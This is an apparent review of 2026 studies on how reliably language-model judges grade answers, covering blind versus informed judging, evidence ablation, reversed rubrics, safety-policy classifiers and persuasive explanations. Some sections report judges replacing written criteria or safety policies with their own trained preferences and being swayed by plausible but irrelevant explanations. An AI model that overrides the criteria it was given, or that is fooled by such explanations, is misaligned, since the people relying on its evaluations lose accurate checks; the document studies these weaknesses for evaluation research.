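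The address-only test is better evidence because it changes what the model receives. It shows that memory is enough for most of the models' accuracy, but not that they relied on memory when they also had the page, just as a judge that already knows a shop's policy may or may not use the copy in its prompt. Similar scores don't show that the verdicts were the same either, since two sets of verdicts that are each 78% accurate can differ on as many as 44% of the outlets. Adding the home page closed over a third of the gap between Gemini's address-only score and a perfect one, so Gemini presumably used something on the page, though the wording of the prompt also changed slightly.

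"Lexical associations" and "statistical priors" are also different explanations. The first involves the words on a home page, which are part of the evidence even if they are a poor guide, while the second involves a remembered reputation that isn't on the page. Loru and colleagues mention in the preprint that the models classified right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often even when they saw no content. If so, the vocabulary of the home pages can't fully explain the political pattern, and the outlets' reputations look like a more likely source.

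### Rating outlets by name

Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, gave three models nothing but the name and country of an outlet. They used Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B, and compared their ratings of 27 American and 20 German outlets with those of Media Bias/Fact Check's experts and of people from different political camps. Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the outlets in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For the credibility of the American outlets the results were:

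| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.14 | −0.24 to −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models' correlation with the experts was even higher for the German outlets, at 0.86 to 0.93. Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning because they follow the experts, whose ratings are closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for why Independents hardly agree with the models at all, even though they agree with the experts slightly more than Democrats do. With only 27 outlets, though, none of these correlations is precise.

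The models had nothing to read, so their high correlation with experts could come from a broad knowledge of the outlets or from the experts' ratings themselves, which are on the web. GPT-OSS's short explanations included the name of a rating source 1.8% of the time, and Llama's did so occasionally. Neves and colleagues conclude that both models had seen the expert ratings in training, and they warn that they can't separate evaluation from recall. Agreement with a gold label is weak evidence of judgment if the model may have memorised the label. NewsGuard also appeared six times in Llama's explanations, so the same concern applies to the larger study. Rewording the request or translating it into German made little difference to accuracy, so a model's accuracy can be stable even when it has no evidence to read.

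### Clinicians and missing advice

Medical answers allow a closer comparison, because clinicians have written down what they found missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked three models whether chatbots' answers to patients left out anything important for safety. The study used 540 answers from the MedExpert dataset and 1,281 conversations from the HealthBench dataset, and tried rating scales, checklists and prompts with worked examples.

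The judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones. DeLucia and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so 0.5 is chance. The judges' AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.66. Clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

DeLucia and colleagues then looked at the cases where the judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete. In 24.6% of them the judge and the clinicians named the same omission, in 45.2% their concerns partly overlapped, and in 30.2% their concerns were entirely different. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia.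 A system that rewrote the answer to satisfy the judge would leave out the warning that the clinician considered essential.

These percentages are rough. GPT-5 Mini, also one of the three judges, decided whether the reasons matched, guided by some hand-labelled examples. For HealthBench, the "clinician" verdict came from GPT-4.1 checking each answer against criteria that clinicians had written. The bigger limitation is that the judges and clinicians didn't agree much. Pooled over all judges, the counts from DeLucia and colleagues give 55% agreement where chance would produce about 49%, a kappa of roughly 0.13. Many of the shared verdicts must therefore be coincidences, and two raters who agree by coincidence may well give different reasons.

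Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found a similar split where agreement on the verdict was nearly perfect. Native speakers of eleven languages and a model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the same 179 solutions to maths problems. Kappa between the people and the judge was 0.93 on whether the final answer was correct, but 0.09 on whether a wrong solution showed that a key detail had been noticed and then dropped or misused. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first group much more on the latter question, with a kappa of 0.66.

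Most of the gap between the model and the people came from the prompt rather than from a difference in how they reason about mistakes. When Beesetty gave the same model the instructions that the people had received, word for word, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Different instructions may also explain some of the differences between judges and clinicians, since the clinicians who annotated MedExpert listed omissions by severity while the judges filled in scales and checklists. They are a less convincing explanation for the volunteers in Rome, who chose from the same six criteria as Gemini.

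A model can also give sound reasons for a wrong verdict. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found essentially no relation between the quality of a model's legal reasoning and whether its predicted outcome matched the court's decision.

Two judges can reach the same verdicts for different reasons, and even when they give the same reasons, those don't show what caused the verdicts. Suppose two judges agree with NewsGuard on the same 90% of outlets and both mention transparent ownership. One found the owner's name on the home page. The other recognised the outlet and wrote what reviews of good newspapers usually contain. Comparing them with more experts, or on more outlets of the same kind, might never reveal the difference. Deleting the owner's name from the page could, because only the first judge would then have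 a reason to change its rating.

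## Experiments that withhold the evidence

Deleting an owner's name from a home page is a small case of an experiment that works for any judge with a source to read. The tester runs the judge informed (with the source) and then blind (without it). Apart from random variation between runs, any difference in the verdicts is the source's contribution. If the judge reaches the same verdict without the source, that second verdict came from somewhere else, such as the style of the text or the model's training. (Because of overdetermination, the first verdict may still have rested on the source.)

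Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho ran such an experiment on public datasets that included the correct verdicts. Their two prompts were byte-for-byte identical except for the block containing the source. They ran their main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three times per item and pooled the results to reduce random variation.

### The same judge, blind and informed

RAGTruth, one of the datasets, contains answers that assistants wrote from passages they had retrieved. One user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them, but one passage gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot, so the annotators marked the answer as contradicting its source. The judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When it was given the passages, it flagged the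 answer and quoted the range. Admitting ignorance usually counts in an answer's favour, and the judge needed the passage to see that the assistant could have given a cost.

Kumar and colleagues then compared three judges on 300 RAGTruth answers, 250 of which contained errors. They scored the judges by F1, here based on the overlap between the text a judge flagged and the text annotators had marked. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest judge, scored 0.217 without the source passages and 0.476 with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs between a seventeenth and a tenth as much, scored 0.336 with the passages. The stronger model was therefore worth its higher price only when it had the passages.

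The gap was also wide on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims paired with documents that may or may not support them. Judges are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims they flag and the share of supported claims they do not flag. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0.5. On 1,100 claims, the three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. The scores without documents are a little above chance, perhaps because some unsupported claims are also implausible.

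Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On FRANK, a set of news summaries, the blind judge flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.565. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, and its balanced accuracy rose to 0.769 even though it found slightly fewer of the errors. Unlike the judge that approved the coat reply, these blind judges reported many errors, possibly because their prompt listed types of error to look for. A judge without evidence can therefore be too lenient or too harsh, depending on what the prompt asks.

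If the source supplies evidence the judge lacks, it should help most with errors that can't be detected from the judged text alone. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for them lies. Adding the source lowered the share of errors found by an average of 10 percentage points when all the evidence was in the judged text, and raised it by 21 points when all the evidence was outside it. The cases where the source hurt include translations from English into German and Russian, where the original sentence seems to have distracted the judge from faults in the wording.

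On a larger RAGTruth sample, giving the judge the source raised the share of marked errors it found from 65% to 91%. This gain should be read with caution because it depends on how complaints were matched to errors. The judge wrote its complaints in free text, and a small language model decided which complaints matched which errors. Under a stricter rule, which gave credit for quoting the faulty words, the judge found 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it. The stricter rule isn't obviously better, because it rewards a judge without the source for quoting nearly everything. The F1 scores and the results on LLM-AggreFact don't depend on this matching.

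### Other texts in place of the source

Removing a source also shortens the prompt and changes its format, and either change might affect the verdict. Kumar and colleagues checked this by replacing the true source with another item's source of the same length. With the wrong source, the judge found 76% of the marked errors, up from 61% with no source, but its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the true source, it found 92% and raised 7.5 false alarms. Extra text therefore changes verdicts, but it doesn't explain the benefit of the true source. An unrelated document also makes almost any claim look unsupported, so the control isn't neutral.

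Many evaluation systems already store a reference answer, which a judge could use instead of the source. In FRANK, the reference is a human-written summary of each article. A judge with only the reference scored 0.552, no better than the blind judge. A judge with both the reference and the article scored 0.618, well below the 0.769 it reached with the article alone. Adding the reference removed 82% of the gain in precision from seeing the article, where precision is the share of a judge's complaints that are right. A good summary leaves out most of the article, and two good summaries may leave out different things. The judge apparently treated facts missing from the reference as false, even when they were in the article.

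On questions with a single correct answer, the judge did best when it was given that answer as a reference. Its balanced accuracy on question answering was 0.919 with the reference alone, 0.852 with the background text alone, and 0.645 with neither. Part of this advantage is trivial, since a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge only has to match the two.

The judge also needed surprisingly little of the source, although someone still had to pick the right sentences. Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, and it found 98% as many errors as it had with the full text. It raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36. When they removed those sentences and kept everything else, false alarms nearly tripled.

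An incomplete source can be worse than none. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), LLM judges used a publisher's record of replacements to decide whether cited documents were still in force. With a correct record, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some replacements from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer of the affected outdated citations than they had from the texts alone, usually without comment. They seem to have taken a missing entry as a sign that the document was current. When a label warned that the record was unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges largely returned to their performance with the texts alone, including the false alarms.

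### Acting on a blind judge's advice

A wrong verdict does more damage when another model acts on it. Kumar and colleagues had models answer instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as length and format. A judge then reported faults, the model revised its response, and the program counted how many requirements the new version met. They repeated the experiment with question answering and arithmetic:

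| After one revision | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Advice from the blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Advice from the informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No advice, only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| A checker's report of actual failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction task, the blind judge's advice led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331 that they had already met. The judge had wrongly marked more than half of the broken requirements as unmet, and the rest broke as side effects of other edits. Models that received no advice fixed 98 and broke only 56. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round of blind advice and to 68% after three.

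This judge was unusually blind, because it saw the response but not the instruction. In a later run on the same 300 responses, it saw the user's request with only the checkable requirements removed, as if a company had put them in a separate prompt. Revisions that followed its advice still broke 66 requirements and fixed 28. The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. In question answering, the blind judge's advice did about as much harm as a bare instruction to revise, and in arithmetic the bare instruction did far more harm. A model told to revise a finished calculation, with nothing new to check it against, may simply change a right answer.

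Blind advice from a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also left the results below their starting point on all three tasks. Its informed advice improved all three, which Gemini's had not done. The harm from blind advice therefore looks more general than the benefit from informed advice.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before running most of these experiments, and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the numerical threshold, although 50 went in the predicted direction. The simple contrasts between blind and informed judges mostly held up, but most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed, including one that the source would help more on questions with a greater variety of possible answers. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify the dates, and they finished the first RAGTruth comparison before writing the first prediction.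 It seems sensible to trust the direction of the main results more than their exact size.

### Removing the sentences a judge cites

A blind run removes the whole source, including parts that the judge never used. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) remove only the sentences that the judge cites. The judge reads a claim and a set of numbered sentences, labels the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and cites sentences to support its decision. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for up to four rounds.

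If a judge depends on the evidence it cites, it should change its verdict to "not enough information" when that evidence is removed. One judge correctly found that the evidence supported the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the relevant sentence was removed, the judge kept its verdict and cited a different sentence, which didn't support the claim.

The main metric compares accuracy before and after the first deletion. With *a<sub>r</sub>* for accuracy after *r* deletions, still measured against the original labels,

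$$g_r = \frac{a_r}{a_0}, \qquad \text{immediate sensitivity} = 1 - g_1$$

A judge that always abandons its verdict after the first deletion has a sensitivity of 1, and a judge that never does has a sensitivity of 0. The judges hardly ever switched between "supported" and "refuted", so a fall in accuracy nearly always means that the judge abstained. The table gives the share of accuracy that survived on FEVER, a set of claims about facts in Wikipedia. The last two rows are versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Deng and colleagues trained further:

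| Judge | Accuracy with all sentences | Share left after one deletion | Share left after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama, ordinary training | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama, REAL | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence provided, but this is too strong for Gemini and Qwen. A verdict that came purely from memory should survive the fourth deletion about as well as the first, and these two models' verdicts almost never survived the fourth. The models had also cited only about two thirds of the sentences that human annotators considered evidence, so the rest stayed in the prompt after the first deletion and could justify the same verdict. Deng and colleagues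 acknowledge that this leftover evidence makes it hard to tell whether a model is using the text or its memory.

Memory better explains the other two. Llama kept 32% of its accuracy to the end on FEVER but only 7% on SciFact, a set of claims about scientific papers. GPT-4o mini kept 22% and 1%, respectively. Facts about famous bands appear much more often in training data than the findings of a particular experiment.

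Deng and colleagues propose a training method, REAL, that uses each claim twice, once with all the sentences and the correct verdict, and once with the supporting sentences removed and "not enough information" as the correct response. They had three other models look for supporting sentences that the annotators had missed, so that none would remain in the second version. The trained judge reached an immediate sensitivity of 0.99 on FEVER and at least 0.92 on three other datasets that it hadn't trained on.

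The two trained versions of Llama are almost equally accurate, at 96.2% and 95.7%, but when the evidence is removed, the ordinarily trained version keeps nearly all its verdicts and the version trained with REAL keeps almost none. Accuracy scores on complete documents would not reveal this difference. The ordinary version may be relying on memory, but it may also just have learned that the answer is never "not enough information", because Deng and colleagues left out all claims with that original label and so its training included no examples in which abstaining was right. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, the REAL version was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 75% compared with 84%.

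### When added evidence changes nothing

Adding evidence doesn't always make a judge more accurate. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately a model, Qwen3.5-122B, judged whether formal mathematical statements matched their informal versions. The formal statements were written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. A translation might drop a condition and become false when a variable is zero. The researchers then gave the model evidence from automated checks of the formal statement, such as a counterexample or a proof that its assumptions contradict each other. The model's accuracy was 0.845 without this evidence and 0.840 with it.

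The checks found a counterexample or contradictory assumptions in only 47 of 1,527 statements, and the judge had already rejected 40 of those on its own. Changing the other seven verdicts could move its accuracy by at most half a percentage point. When Che and colleagues let the evidence overrule the judge, five of the seven changes were improvements. So we can't tell much from the unchanged average about whether the judge used the evidence, especially as individual verdicts may have changed in both directions.

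This test also differs from withholding a shop's return policy, which the judge could not have worked out from the reply about the coat. Here the judge had both versions of the statement in both runs, and the added evidence was a counterexample that followed from the formal version. In principle, the judge could have found it without help.

### Judging from memory

A model that knows the answer to a question may be able to grade other answers to it without a source. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 business and finance questions written by professionals and 40 questions on maths and reasoning. Human experts graded 1,200 responses from six models. Five of those models then acted as judges, and one of their tasks was to pick the correct response from a pair.

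Because each judge had also answered the questions itself, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. For GPT-4o, kappa with the experts was:

| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o got right | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Difficulty can't explain most of the drop to 0.30. The questions that GPT-4o got wrong are presumably harder, and their answers might be harder for anyone to grade, but its kappa on them was 0.83 when it had a correct reference. Favouritism may explain some of the drop, since the judges were more likely to accept a wrong response if they had written it themselves. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average kappa over the five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from another question,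 and 0.69 with the right one, so the benefit of a reference didn't come from the extra text.

When GPT-4o graded against its own answers, it did better on the questions it had got right and worse on those it had got wrong. Kumar and colleagues tested a blind judge that rejected 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and only 20% when it didn't, possibly because seeing the question also led it to grade against an answer of its own. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that a judge may similarly penalise valid methods it doesn't know. Using a stronger model instead of experts to write the references isn't safe by default. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for a popular benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

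A judge with a kappa of 0.78 isn't guessing every time it gives a verdict from memory. Many of the finance questions include all the figures, so a judge that knows the accounting rules can work out the answer, and a verdict that stays the same without a reference may rest on correct knowledge. On the questions it can't answer, the same judge is much closer to guessing, but it returns its verdict in the same format, so the reader can't tell which kind of question it was. Finding out requires the correct answer, which the reader could then include in the prompt.

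## Experiments that change the evidence or the criterion

Removing a shop's return policy from the prompt makes the judge's task incomplete. A good judge might then abstain or go by what most shops allow, and keeping its verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Changing the policy from 30 days to 60 keeps the task complete and makes a reply that says 60 days correct, so a judge that still rejects that reply is wrong.

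Altering the evidence is a stricter test than removing it. When every item comes in two versions with opposite correct verdicts, a judge that gives both versions the same verdict is right exactly half the time, however good its prior is. A tester can also keep the item the same and reverse the criterion. Either way, someone has to check that the change reverses the correct verdict, because otherwise correct verdicts will be marked wrong.

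### Reversing the answer

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried both kinds of reversal on HealthBench, where clinicians wrote the criteria for answers to health questions. A criterion might require the answer to name a suitable drug and its correct starting dose. For each of 500 conversations, they picked one criterion and had a small language model, Mistral-7B, write one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then assessed each answer separately. The 493 usable pairs came out as follows:

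| | Violating answer judged "not met" | Violating answer judged "met" |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfying answer judged "met"** | 186 (37.7%) | 107 (21.7%) |
| **Satisfying answer judged "not met"** | 112 (22.7%) | 88 (17.8%) |

The judge reversed its verdict correctly in 37.7% of the pairs. Tossing a coin for each answer would get 25% of the pairs right, so the judge did better than guessing, but not by much. It was right on 60% of the individual answers.

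The table fits random variation better than it fits a judge with a fixed verdict on each criterion. Bagaria and colleagues instead take it as evidence that the judge fails to update its decisions. The verdict was "met" for 59% of the satisfying answers and 40% of the violating ones. If the two verdicts in each pair had been independent draws at those rates, they would have matched in 48% of the pairs. Fixed verdicts would have matched more often than that, but the actual figure was 44%. The judge ran at a temperature of 1.0, and the study did not repeat identical prompts, so we can't tell how much of the result was random variation.

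The test material is another possible source of error. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand, but they acknowledge that Mistral-7B may still have failed to make some answers do what was intended. For example, an answer meant to violate a subtle medical criterion may meet it by accident, in which case an unchanged verdict is correct.

### Reversing the criterion

In the other experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the answers fixed and had Mistral-7B turn each criterion into its opposite. They used 1,000 conversations, with answers from a Gemma model and a Llama model. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

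These figures look worse than the 37.7%, but they are harder to interpret. For Gemma's answers, the judge gave "not met" for both the criterion and its opposite in 824 cases, and "met" for both in only eight. Two "not met" verdicts are a mistake only if one of the two criteria must hold. An answer must either mention a dose or not mention one, so exactly one of those criteria holds. But an answer about headaches may neither recommend emergency care nor advise against it, so "not met" is correct for both. If exactly one criterion in every pair had held, half of all the verdicts should have been "met", but the share was only 9% for Gemma's answers and 19% for Llama's. So either the judge is heavily biased towards "not met", or many of the pairs allowed an answer to fail both criteria.

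Bagaria and colleagues write that the problem is "not a model capacity limitation", but their study can't establish that because it used a single judge of about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. There is some evidence that larger judges make related mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case in which the rubric required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro approved an English answer because it matched the language of the user's prompt. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer for lacking a statement that the rubric hadn't asked for. In both cases the judge replaced the written criterion with one of its own. These errors were selected as examples, so they don't show how often such judges make them.

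*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) includes the repeat runs that Bagaria and colleagues lack. The researchers reversed the numbers on a rubric's levels but kept the definitions, so the description for a 5 on a five-point scale became the description for a 1. They converted the new scores back to the original scale and compared them with the old ones. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the two sets of scores agreed no more closely than two identical runs did, and every judge was affected to some degree. Judges apparently associate high numbers with good answers, and the written definitions don't completely override that association.

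### Predicting a verdict from the rubric alone

Before the reversals, Bagaria and colleagues tried to predict the judge's verdicts without using any answers. They trained a classifier based on PubMedBERT, a small language model for medical text, to predict each verdict from the wording of its criterion. They used about 54,000 criteria from HealthBench and kept a fifth of them out of training to test the classifier.

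Always guessing the more common verdict would be right in 76% to 89% of cases, depending on which model wrote the answers and the part of HealthBench. Bagaria and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, on which that strategy scores 0.5. The classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.88. Classifiers also did better than chance on ResearchRubrics, a set of criteria for answers to research questions outside medicine.

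The classifier could predict the judge's verdicts without seeing the answers even if the judge assessed them correctly, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose that 90% of answers meet each of the easy criteria, which make up half of the total, and only 10% meet each of the hard ones. Someone who knew which criteria were easy and which were hard could predict a perfect judge's verdicts with 90% accuracy without reading any answers.

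Bagaria and colleagues concede that difficulty could explain the result, which is why they ran the reversals. But their claim that the correct label "should not be recoverable from the rubric alone" is too strong. "Fails" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge called unmet, but this is also inconclusive, because a criterion that describes a fault, such as failing to mention emergency care, should be unmet whenever the answer is decent. A better test would train the same classifier on clinicians' verdicts about the same answers. If the judge's verdicts were easier to predict than the clinicians', that would suggest the judge was relying on the wording of the criterion.

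### Broader claims and stronger claims

Chen and colleagues checked more carefully that their edits changed the correct verdict. Their judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. One model edited the claims, a model from another family checked the edits, and three people labelled all 478 resulting pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. A pair counted only if most annotators confirmed the intended effect. This left 246 of the 288 relevant edits but only 96 of the 190 harmless ones, largely because the annotators disagreed about whether lengthening a sentence changed what it claimed.

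They then measured seven judges, in a design that covered four domains. The table gives invariance (*S*), responsiveness (*R*), and *R* for two kinds of relevant edit:

| Judge | *S* | *R* | *R*, broader claims | *R*, stronger claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
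| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, a relevant edit changes the verdict almost six times as often as a harmless one, so the judges clearly respond to the content, but they still miss about two thirds of the relevant edits. In some of these cases, the judge may have lowered its score for an exaggerated claim without crossing the cut-off. All seven judges are also fairly small or cheap models, and the best did far better than the worst, so a leading model might do better still.

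The claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin" can be overstated in two ways. Changing "this basin" to "all basins" makes the claim broader, because it now covers places that nobody studied. Deleting "may" makes it stronger, because it still concerns one basin but presents a possibility as a fact. Judges catch the broader claim more often than the stronger one.

The average gap in *R* is 0.121, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.052 to 0.189. It has the same direction for all seven judges, although it is only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. Chen and colleagues expected a gap before they measured it, because a removed hedge leaves nothing for the judge to notice, whereas a word like "all" is on the page. This can't be the whole explanation, because added words such as "substantially" are also on the page, and judges caught only 23.5% of them, compared with 21% of removed hedges.

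The division isn't sharp either. Deleting the conditions under which an effect was observed counts as strengthening, yet judges caught 38% of those edits, a higher rate than for two of the four kinds of broadening. Chen and colleagues afterwards tried a different grouping, which fits the results about as well. The results for particular edits seem safer to rely on, and they suggest that a judge of research summaries will often fail to catch unjustified confidence.

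Chen and colleagues also state in the abstract that asking a model for accuracy has opposite effects on the two kinds of exaggeration. In the body of the paper, however, they list this effect as a prediction and have not yet measured it.

### Gold labels that surface features can predict

If judges miss so much, ordinary validation against gold labels should have revealed it. Chen and colleagues suspected that the labels were too easy to reproduce. They tried to predict the labels without the information that should determine them, as Bagaria and colleagues had done with the judge's verdicts.

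Their classifiers used features such as answer length, punctuation, the share of hedging words and short strings of characters. Given two answers to the same question, a classifier had to pick the one the label set preferred, so guessing would be right half the time. The best classifier matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% in RM-Bench. The abstract gives a range of 55% to 67% for five public sets, but the range covers only four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers rather than pairs.

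Removing such a pattern is difficult. RewardBench was designed to stop judges from scoring well by preferring long answers, but a rule that always prefers the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs. A length rule came closest to chance on RM-Bench, which presents each comparison in several styles.

A judge that agrees with 67% of the MT-Bench votes has therefore not shown that it understood the answers. One that agrees with 85% has done something more than the classifier, but its score should be compared with 67%, not 50%. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the classifier's score and the level of agreement among people beside the judge's score. Reporting the judge's score on the pairs that the classifier gets wrong would also help, since surface features can't produce the right verdict there.

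The test shows how much agreement with the labels is possible without reading for meaning. It doesn't show that the labels are wrong or that judges use these features. A longer answer may be better because it is more complete, and the classifiers had access to some content, since strings of three to five characters include many short words. In an extreme case, the classifier was right on 99.6% of the pairs in a dataset by an overlapping group of researchers, where the labels only recorded how each text was produced, so we could learn almost nothing about a judge even from its perfect agreement with those labels.

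### Safety policies that conflict with training

Safety is a useful subject for changing the criterion because organisations want different rules. A novelist's writing tool may need to allow violence that a children's chatbot should refuse. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges a policy and asked them to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe. Professional annotators had recorded each request's topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct label under any policy.

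The judges were about as accurate with their standard policy in the prompt as with no policy. This could mean that they ignored the policy, or that it agreed with what they had learned in training. To find out which, Alloula and colleagues wrote two variants. One classed every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sex as unsafe. The other classed any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for a support group. On a set of requests in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%.

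The judges could usually follow an unfamiliar rule when the texts were harmless. Told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, most classified over 95% of texts about sport and other such subjects correctly. Several did worse when the texts included dangerous requests, which the rule made safe because they didn't mention ball sports. Claude models, among others, got between 15% and 45% of those requests wrong. A company might want a model that won't call dangerous requests safe, but such a model can't apply every policy it is given as a judge.

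Next, Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2", and the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The researchers conclude that the idea of safety had made the judges rigid. This is plausible, but the new prompt also explained the rule for each topic in more detail, which may have helped. The additional changes were not always correct. When judges assessed requests without a reply, balanced accuracy under the self-harm and sex policy rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. When they also assessed a model's reply, their accuracy under the stricter policy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing.

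*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) seems to contradict these results. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and at least 99% of those changes went from unsafe to safe. The results may differ partly because a judge can pass this test by becoming more lenient about everything, without applying the details of the new policy. That would not work for a policy that relaxes the rule on self-harm and tightens the rule on sex, because verdicts on the two topics have to move in opposite directions.

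### Are familiar subjects harder to shift?

Alloula and colleagues also kept the policy fixed and added a short explanation of a slang term or event in the request. The explanation doesn't change the correct label, but it may change a verdict that rested on a misunderstanding. In the set of requests in four languages, judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts. They changed about twice as many in a set of English requests about things that appeared after July 2024, when the training data for many of the models ended. In the English set, the explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06, and explanations of unrelated terms had little effect.

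To test whether familiarity explained the difference, the researchers looked up how often the rarest word in each request appeared in a large sample of web text. The more common that word was, the less often the judges changed their verdicts. We would expect this if a strong prior is hard to shift with new information, but also if the judges were responding sensibly to the explanations. When a judge can already interpret the slang, the explanation adds no information and the verdict should stay the same.

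Frequency is a rough measure because a common word can acquire a new meaning. "LeBron" is a famous name, but one request used it as a sexual euphemism, and explaining this to the judge changed 38% of the verdicts. "Learn Chinese" is also an insult for athletes who play badly, but explaining this meaning changed none. Neither result shows by itself whether the verdicts should have changed.

*Judging Against the Reference* offers cleaner evidence about priors, because there the new information does change the correct verdict. Judges often disregard a substituted reference answer that conflicts with their training. To find out why, the researchers took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. The judge graded against it almost as accurately as it had against the original. Judges can evidently use a substituted reference,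 so their trouble with other substitutes probably comes from the conflict with their training rather than a general failure to follow instructions.

### Plausible explanations and looser standards

A judge can also change its verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that accept images as well as text. Each judge received an image, a question and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The researchers then added an explanation supporting the answer and changed nothing else. According to one such explanation, Ethiopia is second from the bottom in a chart of national incomes because, at the right-hand end, Pakistan's line finishes lowest and Ethiopia's just above it.

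The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. Averaged over the judges, the results were:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% |

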